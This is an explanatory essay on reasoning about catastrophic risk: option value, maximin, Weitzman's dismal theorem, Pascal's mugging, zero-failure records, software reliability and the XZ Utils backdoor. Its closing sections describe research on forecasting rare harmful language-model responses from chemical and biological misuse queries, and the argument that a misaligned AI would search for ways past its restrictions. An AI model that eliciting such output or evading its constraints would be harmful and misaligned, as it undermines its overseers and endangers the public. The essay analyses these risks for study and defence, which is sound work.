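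The haulage firm could face the same problem. Suppose it is considering handing its booking records to an outside supplier and scrapping its own system, which it could never afford to rebuild. The switch would save $100,000 this year. If the supplier is sound, which has an 80% chance, the switch will save a further $500,000 in later years. If not, it will cost $1.5 million. The firm will find out within a year whether the supplier is sound.

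switch now = $100,000 + 0.8 × $500,000 − 0.2 × $1,500,000 = $200,000

wait a year = 0.8 × $500,000 + 0.2 × $0 = $400,000

A manager does better by waiting than by switching now, because she can then avoid the bad supplier. If she compared switching now only with never switching, she would switch, since $200,000 is better than nothing. If nobody were going to learn anything during the year, waiting would be worth only $100,000, the average of the later savings and losses, and she should switch at once. She should also switch at once if she could undo the switch for free, and then go back if the supplier proved unsound.

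Fisher defines *option value* as the gain from choosing after the information arrives instead of before:

option value = E[max(keep, switch)] − max(E[keep], E[switch])

Here "keep" and "switch" stand for the benefits in later years. The firm's option value is $400,000 − $100,000, or $300,000. Option value can never be negative, because someone who learns more before choosing can always ignore the new information. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher remarks that "generations of benefit/cost analysts", himself included, have nevertheless replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages, which leaves option value out.

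A positive option value doesn't always justify delay. If the switch would save more than $300,000 in the first year, the firm should go ahead, because waiting would cost more than the information is worth. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, points out that in climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, which favours waiting for better science, but warming may also be irreversible, which favours acting before the science is complete. Anyone who advises keeping options open has to specify which ones, because delay closes some of them.

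Few researchers have measured how large option value is. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but ordinary questions about what forests are worth mattered considerably more. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, respondents valued waiting a year to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay on average.

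Theorists also disagree about how far the result extends beyond all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the prospect of learning should make people more cautious about irreversible steps in more cases than economists generally recognise. It also finds an exception for people who strongly resist moving consumption from one period to another.

For a catastrophe, the hardest condition to meet is that somebody learns about the danger in time. The firm can hire testers to examine its supplier before it scraps anything. But if people can only find out whether a step is fatal by taking it, waiting a year has no option value because they learn nothing in that time. Anyone who defends a delay by its option value therefore needs a plan for what they would learn during it.

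### Three rules for one precaution

Suppose a precaution means losing 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 10,000 units if the danger is real, but the decision maker doesn't know whether it is. Maximin compares the worst loss under each choice. *Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares regrets instead. Her regret is the difference between what she loses and the least she could have lost had she known the facts. Under this rule, she picks the choice with the smallest maximum regret.

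| Choice | Loss if danger is real | Loss if it is not | Expected loss | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Take the precaution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do without | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000p | 10,000 | 9,999 |

Expected loss is lower with the precaution when p, the chance that the danger is real, exceeds 1 in 10,000. Maximin and minimax regret both favour the precaution whenever p is above zero.

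Maximin and minimax regret give different recommendations when the precaution is expensive. Suppose it costs 6,000. Maximin still recommends it, because 6,000 is less than the possible loss of 10,000. But someone who buys it unnecessarily has a regret of 6,000, while someone who goes without it and suffers the loss has a regret of only 4,000, the loss minus the cost of the precaution. Minimax regret therefore recommends going without. In this simple setting, it favours a precaution only if the cost is less than half the loss, whereas maximin recommends spending 9,999 to prevent a loss of 10,000 even when that loss is almost certain not to happen. Minimising expected loss favours the 6,000 precaution if p exceeds 60%.

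### When the precaution has its own catastrophe

Now suppose that the cheap precaution might itself cause a loss of 10,000, as closing Schneier's nuclear plant might.

| Choice | Neither danger is real | Only the original danger | Only the precaution's danger | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Take the precaution | 1 | 1 | 10,001 | 10,001 |
| Do without | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The worst loss is 10,001 with the precaution and 10,000 without it, so maximin now recommends doing without. This recommendation depends entirely on the loss of 1 from taking the precaution. If the catastrophe the precaution can cause were a loss of 9,990 instead of 10,000, maximin would recommend the precaution again. Both answers would be the same even if the original danger were a million times more likely than the new one. Minimax regret does no better, since the largest regret is 10,001 with the precaution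 and 9,999 without it.

Expected loss still gives a sensible answer. If q is the chance that the precaution causes its own catastrophe, she should take it when:

p − q > 1/10,000

If p is 1 in 100 and q is 1 in a million, the expected loss is 100 without the precaution and about 1 with it. But she has to estimate both chances, and she may have turned to maximin because she found them hard to estimate.

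Decisions with a catastrophe on each side are common. Schneier also gives the example of the Icelandic volcanic ash that grounded European flights in 2010. If the planes flew, they might crash, but if they stayed on the ground, patients might die waiting for organs. Bear Giles, a reader commenting on *Worst-Case Thinking*, replied that Schneier had the wrong worst case. He feared that ash would damage the whole fleet and cut transport for months or years, with medical consequences of its own. If he was right, the worst outcome of flying included the worst outcome of not flying. Maximin compares only the outcomes people list, so its result would then have depended on whether they had thought of damage to the whole fleet.

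### Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) argues for guarding against the worst case wherever a catastrophe could happen. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians may delay a precaution without good reason when it costs money now and its benefits lie in the distant future. The third reason is the difference between *risk*, where people can assign probabilities, and *uncertainty*, where they can't. Economists often call the latter Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

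Sunstein's first two grounds concern people who apply expected loss badly. An official who treats a 1 in 1,000 chance as zero will reject a precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10,000, though its expected benefit is 10. A principle that led him to accept it would only correct his error. The same is true for a minister who puts off a worthwhile sea wall until after an election.

Of the three, only uncertainty could justify a different rule. If nobody can say anything about the probabilities, any figure for expected loss is made up, and maximin doesn't need probabilities. But *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, a later article that mentions artificial intelligence as a possible application, lists three situations in which eliminating the worst case causes serious problems: when doing so imposes high risks and costs, when it eliminates large benefits or "miracles", and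 when it creates uncertain risks of its own.

Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes, so it is easy to overlook the benefits lost by following it. Suppose a new drug might save a million lives, but the worst conceivable outcome with it is one death more than the worst outcome without it. A regulator following maximin would reject the drug. She could avoid that result by using the rule only when the precaution is cheap, gives up no great benefit and brings no comparable danger. The restricted rule is much easier to defend, but to apply it she must judge costs and benefits, and at least roughly how likely they are.

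### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued for strong precaution while still using expected value. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) begins with what people can learn about extremes from limited data. If scientists knew the exact spread of a bell curve, they could be confident that outcomes far from the middle were extremely rare. When they have to estimate the spread, they must allow for the possibility that it is larger than it looks. Averaging over all the possible spreads produces a heavier tail than any single bell curve has, and further observations never entirely remove the extra weight.

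Money matters more to people who have less of it. In a common formula, an extra dollar is worth 1/C² as much to people whose consumption is C times today's, so its value quadruples each time consumption halves.

An invented example shows how the two combine. Suppose the chance that a climate disaster halves consumption n times over is proportional to 1/n⁴. Each possibility then contributes an amount proportional to 4^n/n⁴ to the average value of an extra dollar in the future:

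| Halvings of consumption | Consumption left | Contribution |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 4 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 3% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 105 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 6.9 million |

The contributions shrink at first, then grow without limit, so the average is infinite. If the chances followed a bell curve of known spread, they would eventually fall faster than 4^n rises, and the average would be finite. Discounting doesn't make an infinite average finite, because a fixed percentage of infinity is still infinite. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people today should give up almost everything to make the future slightly safer.

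The largest contributions to the average in the table come from a world with no people in it to value an extra dollar, because nobody could live on a millionth of today's consumption. William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions, but concluded that the theorem's conditions are limited and don't hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. In the example, the average becomes finite if the tail is thin enough or if the value of an extra dollar has a maximum.

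In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answered that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the mathematics he had used to express them. He accepted that the harm might have an upper limit, but thought this limit might be as large as the value of civilisation or even of life on earth. With a finite limit that large, the expected loss is still very sensitive to the tail and, as with capped breach losses, to the limit itself.

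His reply then cited 800,000 years of ice-core records, in which carbon dioxide stayed between roughly 180 and 280 parts per million and never rose by more than 25 parts per million within a thousand years. By 2009 it had reached 385, after rising by 25 in ten years. Anyone forecasting the effects was therefore extrapolating far outside the record.

Weitzman also examined 22 published studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In the median study, the chance that it exceeded 6.4°C was 5%. Nordhaus preferred to treat the studies as repeated observations from one model, which makes the extremes less likely. Weitzman thought most climate scientists would regard them as different models, and said that even a 2% chance would disturb him. When he included carbon that warming might release from soils and the seabed, he calculated about a 5% chance of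 a response above 10°C, though he called his calculations "extraordinarily crude".

His last piece of evidence concerned the formula that turns temperature into economic damage. Economists choose it to match the damage from modest warming, where several formulas agree. Suppose consumption is multiplied by 1/(1 + 0.0025T²) after T degrees of warming. People lose 1% of consumption at 2°C and 20% at 10°C. A formula with a sixth power instead of a square can also give a 1% loss at 2°C, but it gives a loss of more than 99% at 10°C. Observations of modest warming could provide little evidence about which formula is right.

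Nordhaus is more convincing about the theorem, since an infinite expected loss depends on assumptions that a reasonable person can reject. But Weitzman's practical case doesn't require the expected loss to be infinite. A 5% or even 2% chance of warming that could wreck the economy would justify large precautions under an ordinary expected-loss calculation. That case depends on whether those percentages are right, and Weitzman didn't claim much precision for them.

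### Imagination in place of probability

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the CNN version of his essay, Schneier (2010) argues that people are too quick to assume disaster when they lack knowledge. He objects that worst-case thinking neglects half the costs and benefits, and also that it replaces risk analysis with speculation. He says society has moved from probabilistic to "possibilistic thinking", in which people ask only what could conceivably go wrong. He adds that whoever proposes an action must then prove that a disaster is impossible, which nobody can do, so ignorance counts in favour of assuming the worst. His example is the argument for invading Iraq, where not knowing what weapons Saddam Hussein had became a reason to act as though he had them.

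This is a good objection to anyone who treats a lack of evidence as evidence of danger. It is less clear who should bear the burden of proof. Schneier says that people who propose a change should have to justify it over the status quo. That rule doesn't consistently favour the less cautious side, because it applies to a new reactor, or any other new technology that could cause a catastrophe, as much as to a new airport search.

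Some of his readers thought he trusted probabilities too much. One, writing under the name kangaroo, argued that fairly unique events have no known probability distribution, and that inventing one is worse than admitting ignorance. He blamed the banking collapse on invented distributions used to price mortgage securities. Another reader, Neal Lester, pointed to the oil then spilling into the Gulf of Mexico, a kind of accident the industry had dismissed as unthinkable.

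The oil spill shows that dismissing a scenario can be disastrous, but it is a single case chosen after the fact, and nobody keeps a list of feared disasters that never happened. The mortgage example is a warning against false precision, but it doesn't support maximin. A bank that can't estimate its chance of failure still has to decide how much money to hold in reserve, and no amount short of everything would cover every loss it could imagine.

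The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart tried to put the missing half back into decisions about terrorism. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), they asked how many attacks America's extra security spending since 2001 would have to deal with each year to be worth the money. They put the spending at about $75 billion a year and assumed that it removed 45% of the risk. For an attack causing $100 million of damage, such as a successful car bomb in Times Square, the break-even number is:

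$75 billion ÷ (0.45 × $100 million) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year

That is more than four a day. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the spending was excessive and accused officials of neglecting probability by focusing on worst cases.

For an attack that caused $5 trillion of damage, the same formula gives a much lower break-even rate of one every 30 years. So the method can account for catastrophes, but somebody who defends the spending has to argue that attacks this large would happen about that often without it. Others can dispute that claim, which makes it more useful than saying only that such an attack is possible. The formula doesn't include how attackers respond to defences, so an analyst would have to allow for that when estimating how many attacks there would be without the spending.

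### How much expected loss already allows for

Expected value is often enough to justify a precaution, without a special rule such as maximin. If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10,000, its expected benefit is 100 times its cost when the chance of that loss is 1%, and ten times when the chance is 0.1%. Someone who believes either probability but appeals to maximin anyway weakens their case, because critics can then accuse them of ignoring probability.

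The estimate doesn't have to be precise. One expert may put the chance at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 1,000. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100, but both are above the break-even chance of 1 in 10,000, so both experts should buy the precaution. They need to settle their disagreement only if it affects the decision, as it might if a more expensive precaution were available.

If the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even chance, averaging them can still help. Suppose a decision maker thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 2,000, which is five times the break-even chance. The high estimate accounts for nearly all of that average, so being unsure about a probability is not a reason to treat it as zero. If she has no idea how to weight the estimates, she could use robust optimization, or spend money on learning more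 before committing to anything irreversible.

Some protection against rare events is also almost free. Another of Schneier's readers, Clive Robinson, noted that rare disasters often share features with common ones, so equipment and training bought for the common kind can cover both. Two-step login covers both kinds of attack for the haulage firm, so the manager doesn't need to decide how much weight to give an unprecedented one.

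### Pascal's mugging

Expected loss can also give a large loss too much weight. In 2007 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a thought experiment called *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. Suppose the victim puts the chance that he is telling the truth at 1 in a quadrillion (10^15) and values each life at $10 million. If he threatens more than 500 million people, her expected loss from refusing is greater than $5, so she should pay. If she still refuses, he can simply name a bigger number.

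Almost everybody agrees that she shouldn't pay, but fewer agree on why. One explanation is that bigger threats are less believable. If a threat against ten times as many people is less than a tenth as likely to be genuine, raising the number lowers her expected loss. This fits common sense about liars, but it is hard to show that credibility must always fall fast enough.

Another response is to put a limit on how bad any outcome can count as being. If the limit is low enough, the mugger can't make up for his poor credibility by naming more victims. The drawback is that near the limit, a catastrophe that kills ten times as many people counts as hardly any worse.

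One rule is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, say 1 in a million. But someone following it might ignore a serious danger because it was described as many small ones. If 20,000 separate faults each have a 1 in 2 million chance of destroying a plant, the total chance is about 1%. Related risks would have to be added together before applying the threshold, and the rule doesn't specify which risks are related.

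For practical decisions, the most useful reply is that paying might be as dangerous as refusing. The stranger could be testing whether she gives in to threats, and plan to kill everyone if she does. She has no more reason to believe one story than the other, so p and q are about equal, and the difference between them is what matters. A similar point applies to precautions that wouldn't work. Another commenter on Schneier's essay, HJohn, imagined a comet hitting North America. If no available defence could stop the comet, spending money on one would save nobody, even though multiplying a nearly infinite loss by any positive chance would put the comet at the top of every list of priorities.

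This reply doesn't apply when there is evidence that a precaution makes a catastrophe less likely. The haulage firm knows how ransomware gangs destroy businesses and how protected backups limit the damage, and it has no comparable reason to think that backups would ruin it. A yearly chance of 0.5% is also far higher than 1 in a quadrillion. Homeowners insure against fires that probably have less than a 0.5% chance of happening each year, and this is considered sensible. Anyone who compares a warning about catastrophe, including one about AI, to Pascal's mugging therefore has to show that the catastrophe's probability is minute, or that the precaution is as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it.

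## What a record without catastrophe can prove

People who doubt warnings of catastrophe often point out that none has happened. James Lewis makes this argument about cyberattacks, and the haulage firm's manager could make it about her ten years without a destructive attack. Both arguments rely on a *zero-failure record*, a history in which the feared event has not occurred. Such a record is evidence of safety, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

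### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same chance p of happening in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, a statistician sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This 95% upper bound on p is called the *rule of three*. If p were any higher, a clean record would happen less than 5% of the time.

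In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule of three to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. After 100 operations without one, a surgeon can rule out rates above about 3%. They restrict the rule to more than 30 cases because the approximation is poor below that. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) use the exact formula to plan tests of software that estimates shoppers' ages. To show with 95% confidence that the software fails less than 0.5% of the time, a tester needs 598 successes in a row, compared with 600 under the rule of three.

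A civilization-scale breach would leave much of the world without power, payments or food deliveries for months. None happened in the 19 years from 2007, when a wave of attacks disrupted Estonia's banks and government websites, to the end of 2025. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the yearly chance of such a breach at 3/19, or about 16%. The exact bound is slightly lower, at 14.6%, because there are so few years to count. Hardly anyone claims that the chance is that high, so the record alone rules out almost no one's estimate.

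| Yearly chance of such a breach | Chance of 19 clean years | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 16% | 4% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 38% | 99% |
| 1% | 83% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 10% |

A 1% yearly chance of catastrophe would be alarming, but we would still expect to see 19 years without one. Ruling out a 1% chance would take about 300 such years. Starting the count in the mid-1990s, as Lewis does, lowers the upper bound on the yearly chance only to about 10%.

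Treating each breach, rather than each year, as a trial adds no information, because it only divides the same history into smaller pieces. Suppose there were 20,000 breaches a year, a little fewer than Verizon recorded in its latest edition. Over 19 years that makes 380,000 breaches, so the bound for each one is 3/380,000. With 20,000 breaches a year, the bound for a year is 20,000 × 3/380,000, which is 3/19 again.

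The rule also assumes that p stayed the same throughout. Far more essential services depend on networked computers now than in 2007, and defences have changed too, so the early years may be a poor guide to the coming year.

### Knowledge from outside the record

An analyst who wants to say more than "below 16%" has to start with a belief about the rate, called a *prior*, and revise it using the record. Suppose she thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. Nineteen clean years raise her confidence in the lower figure from 50% to 86%. If her candidates are instead 0.1% and 1%, the range people actually argue about, the same 19 years raise it only to 54%, which barely helps her choose between them.

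Starting with no belief at all doesn't avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive a formula for an observer who begins in "complete ignorance" and has seen no failure for a time t₀:

chance of no failure in a further time t = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 19 clean years, someone who assumed complete ignorance would put the chance of a clean century at 19/119, or 16%, and the chance of a civilization-scale breach within those 100 years at 84%. Most people would find 84% too high because they know something about how power grids work, how fast engineers restore them, who could attack them and what the attackers would gain. Johansmeyer's comparison with hurricane blackouts is one attempt to use such knowledge. It may be wrong, but showing that would require arguments about grids and attackers, since another few clean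 years would add very little evidence.

Some analysts use the upper bound as a cautious substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that this can backfire when someone uses the bound in a further calculation, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". For example, after ten clean years the exact upper bound on the haulage firm's yearly chance of destruction is 26%, and 26% of $10 million is $2.6 million. A manager who treated that as her expected loss could justify spending more than a tenth of the firm's revenue on backups.

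*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism grows when analysts combine several bounds. Suppose a machine has ten parts, any of which can stop it, and each part has passed 300 tests. The bound on each part's failure rate is 1%, and adding the ten bounds gives 10% for the machine. But 300 passed tests of every part provide about as much evidence as 300 passed tests of the whole machine, which would give a bound of 1%.

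### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers met the same limit when they began to rely on software whose failure could destroy an aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a program that must have only a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before its first failure. With ten copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114,155 years, and with 10,000 copies it would take 114 years.

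Littlewood and Strigini started from a common requirement for airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By their formula, a tester who knows nothing else about the software must see it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure before giving it an even chance of running for another billion without failure. Even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met the requirement would have about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years.

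Repairing faults as they appear doesn't help enough, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In an experimental program Butler and Finelli examined, six repairs cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to under 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

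Engineers sometimes build software this reliable, but they have difficulty knowing in advance that they have done so. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Other evidence, such as a simple design or a developer's good history, can raise a tester's confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it falls well short of the strictest requirements.

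*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) argues that the earlier conclusion still held, but denies that it ever set a fixed numerical limit. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so doubts about the tests themselves mattered more, including whether the program that checks the answers is correct. Nobody can speed up the observation of civilization-scale breaches in this way, because there is only one civilization to observe, and only in real time.

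### Cautious conclusions from clean tests

If a conclusion must rest mostly on prior knowledge, a regulator will want to know what happens when that knowledge is vague. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is a method for handling this. The assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend, then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among those consistent with her beliefs.

An example from Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, concerns a safety system that must fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Before testing, an assessor is 75% confident that it does much better, failing at most once in 100,000. She says nothing else. The least favourable prior puts the 75% at exactly one in 100,000, because a better system would be more likely to pass every test. It puts the other 25% just above one in 10,000, because a bad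 system that only just misses the target is the hardest to catch. If the tests are independent, her confidence after n clean ones is at least:

0.75 × 0.99999^n / (0.75 × 0.99999^n + 0.25 × 0.9999^n)

This rises from 75% to 88% after 10,000 tests and 99% after 40,000.

The result depends heavily on the tests being independent. A system may handle a thousand similar demands correctly because they are all easy. At the extreme, every test gives the same result, so a system that passes the first will pass them all. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, point out that a system with a failure rate slightly worse than the one-in-10,000 target would then have about a 99.99% chance of a perfect record, however long testing continued.

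Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that her tests are independent and allows a 5% chance that they are linked in this way. The table shows her case under Salako and Zhao's least favourable prior.

| Tests passed, no failures | Confidence if certain of independence | Confidence with 5% doubt |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 40,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 85% |
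| 300,000 | nearly 100% | 43% |

Her confidence rises to about 90% and then falls, although she never sees a failure. By the rule of three, even a good system that fails once in 100,000 demands has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 independent tests, so by then a perfect record suggests that the tests can't detect failures. If the system might have no faults at all, as a very simple one might, her confidence levels off at about 94% instead of falling, because a faultless system would also produce a perfect record.

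Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that nobody really believes a system's failure rate must be one of two numbers, and that a prior which is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. The method gives a lower bound on the assessor's confidence, and she may have good reasons to be more confident.

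The 19 years may not be independent trials either. If a civilization-scale breach is likely only during a war between major powers, those years, which had no such war, are closer to one easy test than to 19 separate ones.

### Near misses

A clean record doesn't reveal whether attackers ever came close. For that, analysts can look at near misses, events that needed only a step or two more to become the event of concern:

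yearly chance of catastrophe ≈ near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

Four near misses in 19 years, each with a one in ten chance of becoming a catastrophe, would imply a yearly risk of catastrophe of about 2%. People usually disagree about how likely a near miss is to become a catastrophe.

They disagreed about it in 2024 over XZ Utils, a free set of data-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing helpful work on the project, gained the right to publish new versions, and released one containing a backdoor in February 2024. The backdoor let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the standard tool for managing servers remotely. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer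 than they should. He traced the delay to the backdoor and published a warning on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached several test versions of Linux but not the stable versions that most companies use.

Some people saw this as evidence of fragility. A patient attacker had deceived an overworked volunteer, and the discovery depended on one engineer's curiosity about a small delay. Others thought the defences had worked, because anybody could inspect the code and Linux distributors test new software before putting it into stable versions.

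The speed of the discovery favours the optimists only if we assume there was a single backdoor. In that case, if somebody has a 10% chance of noticing it in any given week, the chance of finding it within five weeks is 41%. If the weekly chance is 1%, it is only 5%. But if attackers had planted 20 backdoors, each with a 1% weekly chance of being noticed, there would be a 63% chance of finding at least one within five weeks, and most of the others would still be in place. In either case, the public would see only that an engineer had found one backdoor.

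A search for hidden backdoors would be more informative than further near misses of this kind. If auditors checked 300 randomly chosen similar projects with a method that reliably detects backdoors and found none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on the share of compromised projects.

The XZ Utils backdoor is also weaker evidence about catastrophe than about espionage. It would have given its owner access to a huge number of servers, but a civilization-scale breach would also have required the owner to decide to wreck them and others to fail to restore them. I would count it as a near miss for the largest breach in history, but only as a possible early step towards a catastrophe.

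### When nobody is left to keep the record

Some events can't appear in any record because they kill everyone who might write it. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom examine this problem for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. They argue that estimates of how often such disasters happen, when based on Earth's past, will tend to be too low because of an *observation selection effect*: a planet with a worse past would have no one on it to make the estimate.

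If 1,000 planets each face a 50% chance of a disaster that only a tenth of affected planets survive, about 500 will escape it and about 50 more will be hit and survive. Only 9% of those 550 surviving planets will have had the disaster, although the true chance was 50%. If no planet could survive the disaster, no surviving planet would have had it, whether the chance was 1% or 99%.

A survey of existing haulage firms has the same gap, because it leaves out firms that were destroyed. Researchers can fill it by looking up firms that closed, such as KNP, but they have no comparable list of extinct civilizations.

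Critics reply that survival is evidence. Suppose a woman plays Russian roulette 50 times with a revolver that is either empty or has one bullet in its six chambers, spinning the cylinder each time. If it were loaded, she would have about a one in 9,000 chance of surviving. She couldn't have observed her own death, but if she is alive at the end, she has excellent grounds for thinking the revolver was empty. By the same reasoning, a dangerous universe has fewer survivors than a safe one, so finding oneself alive is evidence for a safe one.

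Defenders of the selection effect can answer that the player existed before the game started. Humans exist only because nothing sterilised the Earth over the billions of years before them, so they couldn't have placed a bet beforehand. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason in that case. The disagreement matters much less for recent dangers. People alive in 2007 already existed, like the player, so their survival is ordinary evidence about the years since, but only as much as 19 trials can provide.

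The effect also doesn't apply to disasters that leave witnesses. Billions of people would remember a civilization-scale breach, so the record would include one if it had happened. Even for extinction, the argument shows only that a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, not that the risk is high.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Unlike historians, developers of AI language models can run the same system again to look for failures that the first result didn't show. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, used the small chance of such responses to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in testing.

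They begin by measuring, for each test query, the probability that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. They call this the *elicitation probability*. It can be one in a million for a query that has never actually produced the behaviour. They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows as they draw more queries. Write Q(n) for the level that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests a power law:

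−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Jones and colleagues fit C and k to the ten most dangerous queries in the test set and extend the curve. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of about one in 30,000. The negative base-10 logarithm of the chance falls by a quarter, from 6 to about 4.5. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 100,000 will have a chance of about one in 340.

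In their main test, researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to get instructions for making it. They measured how likely four Anthropic models were to give a particular harmful answer, and used small samples of the queries to predict the worst case in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

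Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. The other 28% must therefore have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that assumed a lognormal curve. As with breach losses, a curve that fits the ordinary cases well can badly underestimate the extremes.

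These results depend on future queries coming from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, and they acknowledge that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model. If an attacker keeps rewording a request until it works, those queries don't come from the same source as the test queries. The longest forecasts also covered only about three powers of ten, while popular models answer billions of queries a day.

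Several papers from 2026 take up the idea. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to predict the worst case in the other 70%, and found the predictions reliable. This test is easier than it sounds because the set consists of 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each, so a random split puts versions of the same request on both sides. The larger part is also little more than twice the size of the smaller. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* applies the forecasting method outside language models and trains systems to make their worst failures easier to predict.

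Two later papers describe unsolved problems. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) warns that a deliberate or accidental change in the queries can make catastrophic failures much more common. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026) notes that OpenAI's method of simulating a model's deployment loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough. It adds that testers who deliberately search for the worst failures learn how a model fails, but not how often it would fail in normal use.

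Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, using real user queries. Developers would notice a change in those queries sooner, and could act when the highest elicitation probability started to rise. This would work for failures that build up gradually over many queries, but it would give no warning of a failure that first becomes likely when somebody thinks of a new kind of request.

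## The case for judging advanced AI by its worst outcomes

Forecasts of rare language-model failures treat a model as something that occasionally goes wrong. Many people who fear a catastrophe from AI have a different worry, which is that a capable system could look for a way past its restrictions on purpose. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A capable, misaligned AI system would search for failures in whatever constrains it.
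2. One failure that its makers overlooked could be enough.
3. The result could be irreversible.
4. So a system's typical behaviour is weak evidence that it is safe.

The first premise is about what a misaligned system would do. Much of the disagreement is about a separate question, which is how likely anyone is to build one.

### Security mindset

The best-known defender of the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue about computer security, he explains why ordinary use can miss a flaw that an attacker will find. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, a random input has a 1 in 10^2300 chance of causing trouble, so even at a billion random inputs a second, nobody would ever see the program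 fail. But an attacker who understands the program may be able to work out one of the bad inputs and send it on the first day.

Yudkowsky adds that rare failures become likely whenever a process searches for unusual states and selects them, even if the process isn't hostile.

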